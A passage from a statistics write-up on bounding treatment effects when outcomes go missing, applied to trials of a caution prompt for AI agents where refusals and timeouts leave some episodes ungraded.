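| Gradeable | 420 | 470 | 480 | 330 |
| Harmful | 40 | 40 | 140 | 80 |

For repairs, the analyst trims 50 episodes from the prompt arm, which leaves 0 to 40 harmful ones among 420, compared with 40 in the control arm. For account changes, the analyst trims 150 episodes from the control arm, which leaves 0 to 140 harmful ones among 330, compared with 80 in the prompt arm. In total, the prompt produces between 100 fewer and 80 more harmful results among the 750 always-observed episodes, an effect of −13.3 to +10.7 points. This range is slightly narrower than before, and the analyst gets the 75% from the data instead of having to assume it.

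In Job Corps, relaxing monotonicity made the week-90 result much less certain. Semenova first used 28 baseline characteristics only to determine whether the programme made each person's wage more or less likely to be observed, and the bounds on the wage effect ran from −2.7% to +11.1%. Using the same characteristics for trimming as well narrowed the bounds to −0.5% to +9.1%. A machine-learning method that chose from 5,177 characteristics gave bounds of 4.0% to 4.6%, close to Lee's original figure, but the effect was statistically significant only on the assumption that few of those characteristics matter.

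Samii and colleagues use random forests, which average many decision trees, to estimate from baseline data whether the intervention makes each person's outcome more or less likely to be recorded, and what share of outcomes to trim. In the conversation experiment, the resulting bounds on the effect on warmth towards the other party's voters were 0.27 and 0.36 on a rescaled thermometer, both significantly above zero. Allowing both directions without this adjustment for baseline data had made the bounds much wider.

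The forest method from Samii and colleagues still fails if the intervention makes some people drop out and keeps others with the same recorded characteristics in the trial. It does allow an unrecorded trait, such as interest in politics, to influence both who stays and what they answer, which would bias weighting or imputation. If the unrecorded trait affects only whether the intervention makes someone drop out or stay, and is unrelated to the outcome, weighting works and the forest method doesn't. They consider that situation less common.

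### Stratified trials and several versions of an intervention

Experimenters often sort tasks into small groups of similar ones, called strata, and randomise within each. Ferman and colleagues show that Lee bounds remain valid if experimenters assign the same share of tasks to the intervention in every stratum. But the usual standard errors are too large because they ignore the balance that stratification creates. Correcting them shortens the confidence intervals and leaves the bounds unchanged.

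If the share assigned to the intervention differs between strata, the arms contain different mixes of tasks before any outcomes go missing. Suppose an intervention has no effect, 10% of short tasks and 30% of long ones end in harm, and the experimenter assigns 500 of 1,000 short tasks but only 200 of 1,000 long ones to the intervention. The harm rates are 15.7% with the intervention and 22.3% without it. Ferman and colleagues, who still assume monotonicity, correct this by weighting each unit according to its chance of being assigned to its arm. They then trim one overall share, because a small stratum may have too few graded units to trim separately.

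Lee and Liu extend the bounds to interventions that come in several strengths. Suppose 90% of episodes are gradeable with no caution prompt, 93% with a mild one and 80% with a strict one. Lee and Liu assume that any episode gradeable under the strict prompt would also be gradeable under the other two conditions, so the always-observed share is 80%. The analyst then trims 11% of the graded episodes from the arm with no prompt, 14% from the mild arm and none from the strict arm.

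This assumption does not restrict how the mild prompt compares with no prompt, so the mild prompt may save some outcomes and lose others. But even a comparison between those two arms covers only episodes whose outcomes would be recorded under the strict prompt. Adding or removing a version of the intervention can therefore change which episodes the result applies to.

### The same episode in the other arm

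Language models are partly random, so whether an episode would have finished in the other arm depends on how researchers pair runs across the arms.

One option is to reuse the same random numbers, but changing the prompt changes the probability of every word, so the two runs soon have little in common. Another option is to treat two separate runs of the same task as a pair. If a task finishes in 90% of runs without an instruction and 80% with it, and the runs are independent, both runs finish in 72% of pairs, and only the run with the instruction finishes in 8%. With independent runs, monotonicity fails whenever both completion rates are strictly between 0% and 100%.

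The effect in the always-observed group can depend on how runs are paired. In the earlier example, a task ends in harm in 20% of runs, and the only change the intervention makes is to crash half of the harmful runs and a tenth of the harmless ones. Pairing each run with an otherwise identical run gives an effect of zero in that group. Pairing runs independently gives a harm rate of 12.2% with the intervention and 20% without it, an effect of −7.8 points. No experiment could show which pairing is right, because both predict the same results in each arm.

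Bounds avoid this problem because they use only the results within each arm. The Lee bounds in this example run from −12.2 to +9.8 points and contain both answers. For the ask-first trial, the bounds at the smallest possible always-observed share run from −22.9 to +17.1 points and hold under any pairing.

To get a group that doesn't depend on pairing, an experimenter can define it by task. For example, they could use pilot runs to find tasks that finish at least 95% of the time in both arms, then use new runs of those tasks in the trial. If completion rates stayed that high, worst-case bounds would be at most 10 points wide. The result would apply only to those tasks, which the experimenter could list.

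### Is the always-observed group the right one?

In an ordinary trial, nobody can list the members of the always-observed group, but an analyst can often describe the group's makeup. In the caution-prompt trial, repairs make up 420 of the 750 always-observed episodes (56%), compared with 50% of all episodes.

The always-observed group excludes every extra refusal the prompt causes and every loop it prevents. These are the cases that matter most to a company that will use the prompt in every episode. A prompt whose only effect was to make agents refuse the most dangerous requests would have no effect in this group.

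Viviens replies that the usual alternative, the effect if every unit were observed, assumes that every unit has an outcome and that someone could in principle have prevented the loss. Neither assumption makes much sense for the quality of work that an agent refused to do. For trials with people, Samii and colleagues add the practical argument that an intervention raises the least concern about forcing people into something unpleasant when it is given to those who would stay in the trial whichever arm they were assigned to.

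Their case is strong for undefined outcomes but weak for missing ones, because a company needs to know about any harm a timed-out agent would have done with more time. The worst-case bounds account for that harm.

Even when the outcome is undefined for some episodes, as in the caution-prompt trial, the company can measure two effects across all episodes. The prompt reduced the share of tasks finished from 90% to 80%, and the share of all tasks that ended in harmful finished work from 18% to 12%. Neither figure requires bounds, because refusals and endless loops produce no finished work.
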